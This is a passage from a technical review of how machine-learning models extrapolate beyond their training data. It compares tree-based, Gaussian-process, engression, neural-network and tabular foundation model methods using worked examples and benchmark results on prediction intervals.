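The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first step is ordinary linear regression when λ = 0, but a very large λ makes every coefficient zero, so only the forest remains. Cross-validation chooses λ together with the forest's own settings. The user can also add squares or products of features before the first step.

An unpenalised line fits the ten points of y = 2x perfectly, so all the residuals are zero and the forest adds nothing. The combined model correctly predicts 200 at x = 100, whereas the three-tree forest from earlier predicts 19.

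But suppose the true curve levels off at 20 beyond x = 10. The training data are the same, so the model still predicts 200 and is off by 180, while the ordinary forest is off by 1. The spread of the trees' predictions doesn't indicate this error, because every tree predicts a residual of zero everywhere.

The penalty can also distort the trend. Suppose it reduces the slope to 1.9, which makes the line 1.9x + 0.55. The residuals now rise from −0.45 to 0.45, and if the three trees have the same last leaves as before, they add 0.4 at the upper end. At x = 10 the sum is 19.95, which is almost right. At x = 100 it is about 191, because the forest's correction stays at 0.4 while the line falls further below the trend. Cross-validation can miss the error in the slope because it tests the model on points from the training range, where the forest corrects most of it.

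This could matter in practice, because the combined method tends to use stronger penalties than a Lasso alone. On the concrete data, the average λ was 1.0 for the combined method and 0.08 for the Lasso.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three artificial functions, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. In the extrapolation tests, one feature averaged 0.33 in the training data and 0.83 in the validation data. The combined method had lower errors than the forest in every test, by a wide margin in extrapolation. It also beat the Lasso except on the purely linear function, where their errors were nearly equal. But in all three functions the response is linear in the feature that shifted, so the tests measure how well the method extrapolates when the true trend is linear.

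The concrete data are a better test, since nobody designed them to be linear. The researchers trained on mixes with a cement-to-water ratio below 2 and predicted the strength of mixes with a higher ratio, and the combined method again did better than the forest. They had reason to expect this, because strength is roughly proportional to that ratio under an engineering rule. The method also forecast corn yields better than the forest did. For corn, the researchers added squared temperature terms, which can represent the harm from both heat and cold within the data but would predict negative yields at extreme enough temperatures.

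### Linear regressions in the leaves

A model tree fits a linear regression in each leaf instead of a constant. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* averages many such trees, with randomly chosen thresholds, to continue the trend near the edge of the data. This has an advantage over fitting a single line to the whole dataset, because the slope may be different at the edge.

The disadvantage is that each leaf's slope is estimated from few examples. Suppose the last leaf contains x = 9 and x = 10, and measurement errors change the responses from 18 and 20 to 17 and 21. The slope is then 4 instead of 2, and the prediction at x = 100 is 381. If the errors make both responses 19, the slope is 0 and the prediction is 19. A constant leaf would predict 19 in both cases. With independent errors of equal size, the standard deviation of the slope is about 13 times as large when it is estimated from these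 two points as when it is estimated from all ten, and the resulting prediction error grows in proportion to the distance from the leaf's examples.

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* warns, citing 2007 work by Loh and colleagues, that linear leaves can extrapolate "aggressively and with unjustified confidence". *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) calls unrealistic extrapolation a known problem of linear model trees and limits predictions in two ways. The first limit keeps each prediction no further from the centre of the training responses than three times their largest deviation from it. For y = 2x, the centre is 11 and the largest deviation is 9, so predictions stay between −16 and 38. The second limit, taken from Loh and colleagues, applies only to new inputs, because they can lie outside the range of the training inputs.

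Both limits prevent absurd predictions by abandoning the trend. At x = 100, a model with the first limit would predict 38, and one that stopped at the edge of its data would predict about 20, almost the same as an ordinary forest.

### Gaussian processes in the leaves

A Gaussian process can continue a local pattern with growing uncertainty. Wang and colleagues add such processes to Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). Like boosting, BART adds up the outputs of many small trees, but it draws whole sets of trees from an approximate posterior instead of building a single set. BART's intervals are usually good within the range of the training data but, as with other constant-leaf trees, hardly widen outside it.

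Their method leaves the trained trees as they are. In each leaf, it draws a box around the training inputs. An input inside the box gets the usual constant. An input outside it gets a prediction from a Gaussian process fitted to that leaf's examples, in which the similarity of two inputs is

k(x, x′) = τ · exp(−θ · Σ (x_i − x_i′)² / (2δ_i²))

Here δ_i is the range of feature i within the leaf, θ is 0.1, and τ is the variance of the training responses divided by the number of trees. The sum includes only features that the tree split on to reach this leaf and whose values lie outside the box for at least one test input.

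For example, suppose the last leaf of a single tree holds the points x = 8, 9 and 10 from y = 2x, with almost no noise. The leaf predicts a constant 18, δ is 2 and τ is 33.

| x | Value if the line continues | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 21.9 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 30 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| 19 | 38 | 23.9 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 60 | 18.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 200 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

The prediction follows the line for a short distance, reaches its highest value near x = 15, and returns to the leaf constant. The standard deviation grows too slowly to make up for this. At x = 15, a 90% interval runs from 23.5 to 28.1, which excludes 30. Farther out, the standard deviation levels off at that of the training responses, so Wang and colleagues' claim that intervals widen "quite rapidly" with distance is true only near the data. The levelling-off fits their aim, since they write that a BART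 model should ideally predict essentially according to its prior far from the data. Their method continues the trend near the data but behaves much like a Mondrian forest far from it.

They tested it on four artificial functions of ten features, with 200 training examples. The test inputs came from a distribution 1.5 times as wide, so about half of them lay outside the training range. The next table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals on those outside inputs.

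| Function | BART | BART with Jackknife+ | BART with Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.4% | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| Single index | 29.7% | 30.5% | 47.4% |
| Trigonometric and polynomial | 61.5% | 56.7% | 70.5% |
| Maximum of three features | 77.4% | 79.8% | 87.3% |

Jackknife+ retrains the model repeatedly, leaving out one example each time, and uses the errors on the omitted examples to set the width of its prediction intervals. Those examples come from the training range, so their errors provide little information about errors beyond it.

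The Gaussian processes improve coverage on every function without making the intervals much wider. On the linear function, the average width rises from 5.7 to 6.7, and the typical error falls from 3.5 to 2.5. On the single-index function, however, more than half of the true values still fall outside the intervals, which doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' description of the coverage outside the data as nearly what they wanted. These test inputs were only moderately far from the data, and the function changes more steeply farther out because it depends on the squared distance from a fixed point.

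In simulated treatment studies, roughly 20% of people were certain to receive the treatment and another 20% were certain not to. When the treatment's effect varied between people, coverage rose only slightly, from 75.5% to 77.4% in one setting and from 75.9% to 79.2% in another. The method assumes that the effect doesn't change abruptly where the two groups stop overlapping, and the researchers acknowledge that extrapolation "always requires a leap of faith".

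### A tree that switches to a Gaussian process

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* uses one tree instead of many. An oblique tree splits on weighted sums of features, and here the weights are random, with a distribution learned from the data. Each leaf has both a constant, ȳ, and a Gaussian process with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The distance d of an input from the centre of the leaf's data, scaled by the spread of those data, determines how much each contributes:

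w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − c)/T))

mean = (1 − w)·ȳ + w·μ(x) and variance = (1 − w)·ε² + w·σ²(x)

where c is the threshold, T sets how gradual the change is, and ε² is a small fixed variance. With c = 5 and T = 1, the Gaussian process has a weight of about 5% at d = 2, 50% at d = 5 and 95% at d = 8.

Farther out, the model's behavior depends on the kernel. With a standard kernel that fades with distance, the mean returns to its prior and the variance levels off, as in the table for a single leaf. The paper also uses a kernel with an added linear term, which allows the mean to continue along a line indefinitely. That term's prior variance grows with the square of the distance. Two versions of the same model can therefore fit the training data about equally well but behave in opposite ways far from them.

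The main extrapolation test used y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. All training inputs lay between 0 and 1, and the most distant test inputs lay between 1.3 and 2. The training responses therefore reached only about 6, while the distant ones lay between 7.8 and 12. A tree with constant leaves had to underestimate all of the distant responses, and the new tree had a much smaller error. The function is again linear, so linear regression would have continued it almost perfectly. The average uncertainty also rose with distance, but that alone doesn't show that the intervals contained the true values.

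The new tree had a lower error than its constant-leaf version on 14 of 20 real datasets, the same error on one and a higher error on five, using ordinary random splits. But the researchers tried both kernels on each test fold and kept the one with the smaller error there, which makes the new tree look better than it would in use.

### Learning from noise in the inputs

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, look for information about the region beyond the data in the data themselves. Regression models usually add noise to the response, as in Y = g(X) + η. Engression assumes that the noise enters earlier:

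Y = g(X + η)

A response recorded at x is then the value of g at a slightly different point, which may lie outside the training range.

Suppose that g(x) = x², the training inputs run from 3 to 10, and the noise added to each input lies between −2 and 2 with a median of 0. Since g is increasing, the median response at each x is g(x), which is 64 at x = 8 and 100 at x = 10. The largest responses at x = 8 are also close to 100, so the noise can shift an input by 2. The largest responses at x = 10 are close to 144. They must come from inputs shifted to 12, so g(12) is 144, although no recorded input exceeds 10. If g had risen only to 101 by x = 12, the largest responses at x = 10 would have been about 101.

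This inference needs the whole distribution of responses at each input, whereas ordinary regression estimates only the mean or median. Engression trains a network G(x, ε) that takes a random number ε as an extra input, so that each new ε produces another possible response. It minimises

average of |Y − G(X, ε)| − ½·|G(X, ε) − G(X, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term brings the generated responses close to the real ones. The second rewards variety among them, and without it the network would predict only the median. The total is smallest when the generated responses have the same distribution as the real ones.

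Shen and Meinshausen prove that, given unlimited data, the method recovers g up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the largest training input and η_max is the largest possible noise. The proof requires that

- noise enters before g, is independent of the input, and has a symmetric, bounded distribution;
- g is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, twice differentiable and nonlinear;
- the class of models that the method searches contains the true one.

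If the noise is unbounded, the function is determined everywhere, so more noise helps extrapolation. The ten noiseless points of y = 2x contain no information about the function outside their range.

Whether noise enters in this way is hard to verify. Responses near 144 at x = 10 could also come from measurement errors that grow with x, and they would then give no information about g(12). Shen and Meinshausen analyse a simple case where the noise instead enters after g, the true function is quadratic, and the training data contain only two input values. Engression then approaches the straight line through the two mean responses. For y = x + x² and inputs of 1 and 3, this line predicts 47 at x = 10, where the true value is 110.

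Even if every assumption holds, the advantage has a fixed size. Suppose that g is increasing with a slope of at most L. At distance δ beyond the data, functions that fit equally well can differ by up to Lδ in their predicted medians. Engression reduces this to L·(δ − η_max), or to zero if δ is smaller than η_max. With η_max = 2, the possible disagreement falls by 40% at a distance of 5, but by only 0.2% at a distance of 1,000. Engression effectively extends the range of the data by the size of the noise, and beyond that the possible disagreement grows with distance as before.

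The empirical evidence for moderate distances is the strongest for any method of this kind. The researchers took 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health and predicted one from the other. They sorted each dataset by the predictor, trained on one end and tested on the other. Different cut-offs and directions gave 590 tests. They chose the networks' settings by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above that of the best method in the same test.

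| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 12% | 3% |
| Network predicting the median | 22% | 9% |
| Network predicting the mean | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

The 590 tests reuse the same 30 pairs, so they aren't independent. Still, they cover many real relationships that nobody selected for being linear. Linear regression did much better than the forest, which suggests that in these datasets a trend usually continued for some distance beyond a cut-off.

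### Which answer is right far from the data

Proposed predictions for a classifier far from its training data are equal probabilities for all classes, the class priors, or a continuation of the trend. The first two have no exact counterpart in regression, because no distribution can be uniform over an unlimited range and the closest equivalent to class priors is the mean and spread of the training responses. Continuing the trend makes sense for both classification and regression, and the classifiers with Gaussian weights described earlier already do this.

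The table compares the prediction errors at x = 100 for three ways of continuing the ten points of y = 2x.

| Prediction | The line continues to 200 | The curve stays at 20 | The curve returns to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, the training average | 189 | 9 | 0 |
| 19, the forest's last value | 181 | 1 | 8 |
| 200, the line | 0 | 180 | 189 |

All three curves pass through every training point, so no calculation on those points can distinguish them. The same is true of the functions 2x + c·max(0, x − 10) for any number c. They are identical up to x = 10, but at x = 100 they equal 200 + 90c, which can be any number.

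Shen and Meinshausen make this precise by asking how far apart two functions of a given kind can be at distance δ outside the training range if they agree everywhere within it. For linear functions the answer is zero. For functions whose slope never exceeds L in size it is 2Lδ, since one function can rise at slope L while the other falls at slope −L. For functions known only to be increasing or decreasing there is no limit. More data from the same range don't change these answers, because the function is already assumed to be known perfectly there.

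Continuing the trend with widening intervals still requires an assumption about how fast they widen. Suppose the slope beyond x = 10 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of s. At x = 100, the 90% interval is 200 ± 148s. With s = 1, it runs from 52 to 348 and excludes a curve that stays at 20. The interval includes that curve only if s is at least 1.22, and at s = 1.22 it runs from 20 to 380. The ten points fit a slope of 2 exactly and contain no evidence about whether the slope will change.

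The choice therefore has to come from knowledge of the process and the purpose of the prediction. An engineer with a rule about cement and water has a reason to continue a line, at least for mixes the rule covers. A hospital that receives a record of an impossible heart rate has no reason to continue any trend, because the most likely explanation is a broken sensor. The remaining options are equal probabilities and the class priors, discussed earlier.

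Holding back the edge of the data for testing can provide some evidence, as in the 590 tests of engression. A forecaster could train on x from 1 to 7 and test on 8 to 10, where the line would predict better than the forest. But the line would do equally well on this test whether the curve levels off at x = 10 or continues to rise, because both curves pass through the same three test points.

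## Whether far-away behaviour matters for shifts met in practice

Most of the proofs so far concern inputs that move away from the training data without limit. Sceptics doubt that these results matter much in practice, because the unfamiliar inputs a model meets in use may never go that far. There is also evidence that networks' predictions often become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs, even without a method designed to make them so. The sceptics' case is strong for images but much weaker for tables of measurements.

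### Images stay in a box

The confidence theorem doesn't cover valid images, because their pixel values can't grow without limit. Most photographs can't even be scaled by 8.1, the factor that typically made the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues overconfident on noise. A photograph scaled that much remains a valid image only if its brightest pixel was at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the original almost black. Text has a similar limit, because a language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary and they can't be scaled up.

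Limiting inputs to a valid range doesn't prevent overconfidence, as the earlier test with noise forced back into that range showed. But a theorem about behaviour at infinity doesn't establish how a network behaves within the range, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions often move towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction for a network that has to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, it is the mean and standard deviation of the training responses. Ordinary networks would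 therefore already behave roughly as kernel density networks are designed to.

They tested this on eight datasets, two of which come from a collection called BREEDS.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same kinds of photograph with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome, product images | Photographs, clip art and art |
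| BREEDS, living things and objects | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin images | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces with ages | Blurred faces |

The image networks were convolutional, and the network for reviews was a small transformer. Each test set's unfamiliarity was scored using a simple classifier trained to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could only guess, and a score of 1 means it was always right and certain. The higher the score, the closer the network's predictions were to the optimal constant, fairly consistently across datasets and training losses.

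The networks that predicted a standard deviation predicted a larger one for less familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs therefore can't just be making all of a network's outputs smaller, although smaller logits would make a classifier less confident.

### Why unfamiliar inputs produce small features

Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix. After training, this matrix responds strongly only to the few directions in which the features of familiar inputs lie. The features of rotated digits and noisy photographs lay partly in other directions, so the later layers passed on less of them. The output then depended mainly on the constants that each layer adds.

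To see what these constants produce alone, the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero, and the output was close to the optimal constant. The features also shrank in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without normalisation layers.

In a mathematical analysis of ReLU networks with two classes, training deep and wide networks leads to weight matrices that each respond to almost only one direction. If features miss that direction in even one layer, they nearly vanish. If the last layer has a constant (bias) term, the training examples nearest the border between the classes determine its value. The constant matches the class shares if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which is assumed without proof.

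A network can have low confidence on an unfamiliar image even if its confidence approaches 1 as that image is scaled up. Suppose a two-class ReLU network without bias terms gives a familiar image a score of 5, and so a confidence of 0.993. If each of its six layers passes on half as much of the signal from an unfamiliar image as from the familiar one, the unfamiliar image gets a score of 5/64, or about 0.08, and a confidence of 0.52. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive factor multiplies its score by the same factor, so scaling the unfamiliar image by 64 raises its score to 5 and its confidence to 0.993. At a factor of 640, the score is 50 and the confidence is practically 1.

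The two results don't conflict because they concern different changes to the input. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images, whose norms stayed roughly the same, whereas the theorem scales up an input without changing its direction. The proofs by Kang and colleagues assume that no input has a norm above 1, which rules out such scaling. If one value in a hospital record were 10,000 times too large, the growth in the input's norm would probably outweigh the shrinking.

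### Where the drift fails or falls short

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered MNIST digits to mislead the network, and its predictions moved away from the constant, although the altered digits were easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. The features of these digits were larger than usual, probably because the alterations pushed them towards directions the weights respond to.

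The second exception involved the network that predicts a person's age. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and the researchers suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A user probably couldn't predict this difference between blur and noise in advance, which limits how far they can rely on the drift.

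Some of the evidence is also weaker than the number of datasets suggests. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers made the shift larger by keeping only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the predictions closer to the constant. The unfamiliarity score measures how easily a classifier can separate two datasets rather than the distance between them. Kang and colleagues note that a test set containing only one kind of training image would get a high score, although a network should handle it well.

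Predictions can also stop drifting towards a constant long before they reach it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images. Kang and colleagues would expect this drop, but the optimal constant would give a confidence of 0.1. Average confidence was higher on noise than on CIFAR-100, at 0.825, although noise resembles photographs least.

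Even a partial drift of predictions towards a constant can be useful if the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. On four datasets, this network declined more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier, trained without the option to decline, almost never declined and received much less reward.

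### Success on noise and failure on photographs

The sceptics also argue that a remedy can work far from the data and do nothing nearby. The clearest example is ACET, a training scheme that lowers confidence on noise and inputs near it. The table shows average confidence for CIFAR-10 networks.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
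| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

ACET lowered confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes, but had no effect on CIFAR-100. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852. Someone who tested ACET only on noise would wrongly conclude that it had solved overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

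The improvement on house numbers shows that some of the effect can carry over. Hein and colleagues explain the differences by how similar the images are to the training data. Their MNIST results fit this, since ACET reduced confidence on pictures of clothing from 0.654 to 0.239 but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752. The improvement on house numbers isn't dependable, though, because the network's confidence on that dataset was almost 100% in Dey and colleagues' later test of ACET.

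### Measurements have no such limit

Measurements in a table often have no natural maximum, and mistakes can put a value far outside the training range. Suppose a hospital model expects body temperature in degrees Celsius and someone enters 98.6, a normal temperature in Fahrenheit. If the training temperatures have a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of 0.7, this value is 88 standard deviations above the mean. Ulmer and Cinà study this case, in which one feature grows while the others stay the same. Their proofs describe what a unit error would do, but they simulate such shifts and do not measure how often unit errors occur in hospital records.

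A simple check could reject a body temperature of 98.6 °C, but it could not deal with inputs that are both genuine and new. Power plant operators have to plan output for a heatwave hotter than any day in their records, and engineers want to know the strength of concrete at ages they have not yet tested. Rising trends, such as the corn yields discussed earlier, can also move the correct answer out of the training range. In such cases, the user needs a prediction and a realistic estimate of its uncertainty.

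### Seven engineering datasets

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests this need directly by comparing twelve methods that return 95% prediction intervals. It uses three tests of increasing difficulty for each dataset. The first splits the data at random. The second, a "soft" shift, makes high values of one variable rare in training but common in testing. A row one standard deviation above that variable's average has an 18% chance of entering the training data, while a row one standard deviation below has an 82% chance.

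The third test, a "hard" shift, separates the two sets completely.

| Dataset | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Heating load of buildings (Energy) | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht resistance | Froude number up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Decay of a ship's turbine (Naval) | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
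| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | That fault and a second type |
| Carbon monoxide in city air | March to November 2004 | December 2004 to April 2005 |

The Froude number measures speed relative to a hull's length. In the first five datasets, every test input lies outside the training range, while the last two involve a change in conditions instead. The researchers tuned every method on training data only, as an engineer would have to, and repeated every test with five random seeds.

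The next table gives averages over all seven datasets for some of the methods. Width and error are fractions of the target's range, so an interval of width 1 is as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest target values in the dataset.

| Method | Coverage, random | Coverage, soft | Coverage, hard | Width, hard | Error, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
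| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Ensemble of five ReLU networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Boosted trees with conformal intervals | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

NGBoost uses boosted trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation. Conformal methods adjust their intervals using errors on held-out data. On familiar data, most methods come close to 95% coverage, and they lose little of it on average under the soft shift. Under the hard shift, none of the eleven methods that always give an interval comes close to 95%.

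Under the soft shift, coverage was lower near the edge of the data than on average. For most methods, coverage in the worst subgroup was 0.05 to 0.10 below the average. In three of the datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shifted variable.

### Why calibration could not help the trees

On the Energy data, coverage was 0.02 for the quantile forest, NGBoost and a boosted-tree quantile method. The heating load rises with glazing, but tree predictions stop changing at the edge of the training data. In one run, the quantile forest predicted 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply above a Froude number of 0.35, coverage was 0.00 for every tree-based method.

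These shifts are much smaller than the factors of 2,000 or 10,000 in some of the noise tests. A glazing of 40%, for example, is only one step above the training designs. But a tree's far field begins at its last threshold, so even one step can be enough to reach it.

Conformal prediction raised coverage on the Energy data only to 0.03 or 0.04. In its simplest form, it trains a model on 80% of the training data, measures the errors on the other 20% and finds the value q that 95% of these errors don't exceed. The interval is the prediction plus or minus q. This guarantees at least 95% coverage for any model if the held-out and new points are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

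The three-tree forest for y = 2x predicts 19 for every x above 9.5, so if q is 1, the interval beyond the data is always 18 to 20. The true value is 22 at x = 11, which would require a q of 3, and 200 at x = 100, which would require a q of 181. No held-out point lies beyond x = 10, so the held-out errors cannot include these extrapolation errors. Lawal and colleagues conclude that no method that learns only from the training data can guarantee coverage outside the range of that data.

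The networks did better on the Energy data, where their ensemble predicted 24.5, close to the observed 25.4. This fits the finding in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that trained ReLU networks continue in straight lines. Averaged over all seven datasets, however, the network ensemble's typical error was about twice that of the tree methods. Continuing a trend can evidently produce larger errors than levelling off, even at moderate distances. The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but they were still too narrow.

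### Covering everything by saying little

Gaussian processes had the highest average coverage because their intervals widen with distance from the training data. On the Naval data, a Gaussian process with a standard kernel covered every test point, but its intervals were on average 1.99 times as wide as the range of the target. An interval from the lowest to the highest value in the dataset would have covered every point at about half the width.

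Choosing the kernel using held-out training data lowered coverage to 0.80 on the Naval data but raised it from 0.08 to 0.48 on the Energy data. The Naval intervals were still 1.39 times as wide as the target's range, so many of them must have been badly off centre. The kernel determines how quickly uncertainty grows outside the data, and points inside the data can't show which kernel gives the right growth.

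Tuning in general showed the same pattern. Settings that improved the intervals on held-out training data also tended to improve them on familiar test data (rank correlation 0.33) and under the soft shift (0.40), but there was almost no correlation under the hard shift (0.04).

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to held-out points that resemble the new input and returns an infinite interval if they can't support a finite one. On the five datasets whose test inputs lay outside the training range, it returned an infinite interval 98% of the time. This is sensible, but the few finite intervals were not always reliable. On the concrete data, about eight test points per run received finite intervals, and only 67% of these intervals contained the true value.

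No method was systematically best under the hard shift, though seven datasets would reveal only large differences. The researchers created the five shifts to new ranges artificially by dividing existing datasets, two of which come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests. The results show what happens when inputs fall outside a model's training range, but not how often deployed models receive such inputs.

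### A sensor that stayed in range

Only the air-quality data record an actual deployment over time, and they partly support the sceptics. A low-cost device beside a city road measured gases, temperature and humidity, and the models learned to use these measurements to predict the carbon monoxide reading of an official instrument next to it. When winter began, for each feature, at most 1.6% of the new inputs fell outside the training range.

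The intervals still became unreliable. In one run, they covered 93% to 97% of the readings from held-out hours before December. Each month from December to March, the Gaussian process's intervals covered 69% to 74% of the readings, and the ensemble's covered 77% to 84%. Lawal and colleagues attribute the loss to winter conditions and ageing sensors, which changed the relation between the sensor signals and the true concentration. Because the inputs resembled the training inputs, far-field remedies and distance-based warnings could not have helped much.

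Far shifts may be rarer than near ones, but coverage across the benchmark was much worse for shifts to new ranges. It averaged 0.46 on the five datasets with such shifts and 0.81 on the two with changed conditions.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network, usually a transformer, trained in advance on a very large number of tables. A user gives it a training table and new rows, and it predicts the missing values without further training. TabPFN, the best-known example, was trained on millions of artificial tables and approximates a Bayesian average over the kinds of relation found in them. Its behaviour beyond the user's data therefore depends partly on these artificial tables, which the user never sees.

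Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, tested whether such models can predict answers beyond those in their training table. They turned 114 maths word problems, 100 of them from a set of school problems, into programs and used each program to generate a table. In the main test, a model receives 102 rows and predicts the answers for 26 more. In the harder version, those 26 rows have the largest answers, 96% of which exceed every answer in the training rows. The results table covers the school problems.

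| Method | Exact, random rows | Exact, largest answers | Median R², largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| TabM, a recent neural network | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| Always the largest training answer | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |
| Quadratic regression | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
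| PySR, which searches for a formula | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than always predicting the mean of the test answers. TabPFN v2.5 was the only one of the nine tabular methods with a positive median R², so it usually followed the trend beyond the training answers. Its predecessor did not, so an update can change how such a model extrapolates. The tree methods did even worse than a constant equal to the largest training answer. Cheng and colleagues write that none of them can exceed that answer, but this is strictly true only of the random forest, because boosting adds up the outputs of its trees and the sum can be larger.

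Following a trend is easier than finding the rule behind it. A model that is always wrong by exactly 1 can still have an R² close to 1. With up to 2,048 rows instead of 32, TabPFN v2.5's share of exact answers rose from 16.0% to 62.0% on random rows but only from 3.0% to 8.2% on the largest answers. PySR did far better because it searches for short formulas, which had produced most of the tables. Its advantage would be much smaller on noisy real data.

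The test also provides only limited evidence about distant inputs. Cheng and colleagues sorted the rows by target value, but 82.3% of the test rows had all their main inputs within the training range. Most of the test therefore concerns new combinations of familiar values.

Tests on real shifts give less dramatic results. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine tabular foundation models on three tasks, which concerned loan repayment, lead in children's blood, and whether Americans vote. For the voting task, the training data came from outside the South and the test data from the South, and AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. No model was clearly more robust than the others, and models that did better on familiar data generally did better on unfamiliar data too.

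*TabPFN* (2025), a paper written for statisticians, reports that the TabPFN model sometimes outperformed methods designed for shifted inputs. Such results fit the sceptics' view that, for many shifts, ordinary accuracy matters more than behaviour far from the training data. But a model's AUROC can stay stable even when its predicted probabilities are badly wrong.

Uncertainty estimates from these models can be good within the data. *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) used TabPFN to fill in soil profiles between the points where engineers had probed the ground. The model's nominal 90% intervals covered 89.2% of the true values and were wider in the gaps between probes. In the engineering benchmark, the network ensemble and the boosted trees with conformal intervals also had good coverage on familiar data, but they lost much of it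 under the hard shift. The soil result therefore can't show how TabPFN's intervals would behave beyond the outermost probe.

### The experiment that would settle the question

Sceptics use real shifts but rarely measure how far the inputs have moved from the training data. Most tests of the remedies control this distance but use artificial inputs. A decisive experiment would apply the same models and remedies to shifts that occurred in use and score them separately at each distance.

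Suitable data would come from systems whose correct answers became known later, such as crop forecasts, sensor readings and hospital predictions. Researchers would train every model on the records up to a certain date, with and without each remedy. They would then group the later records by how far each record's most extreme feature lies outside the training range, for example not at all, up to one standard deviation, one to five, or more. They would report the error, coverage and interval width for each group. Lawal and colleagues suggest a related improvement to their own benchmark, varying the dividing line to replace three steps with a curve.

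The share of records in each group would matter as much as the scores. Suppose 99% of records lie within the training range, where a model's 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes, and 1% lie outside it, where they cover only 2%. Overall coverage is then 89.1%, and hardly anyone would notice a problem. Whether the 1% matters depends on whether those records are, say, typing errors or the hottest days of the year.

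Warnings need a separate score, because an unfamiliar input isn't always harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives an example of how to do this. It compares detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5% on fourteen datasets, with shifts whose effect on accuracy ranges from benign to catastrophic.

Inside the training range, records from before the change would need a separate comparison with those from after it. If most of the harm occurred inside the range, as with the air-quality sensor, better behaviour far from the training data would do little to prevent it. If most of it occurred outside, it would still be unclear whether the remedies that work best on scaled noise also work best on real records at the same distance. The results for ACET on photographs suggest that they may not.

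## What the remedies cost on ordinary data

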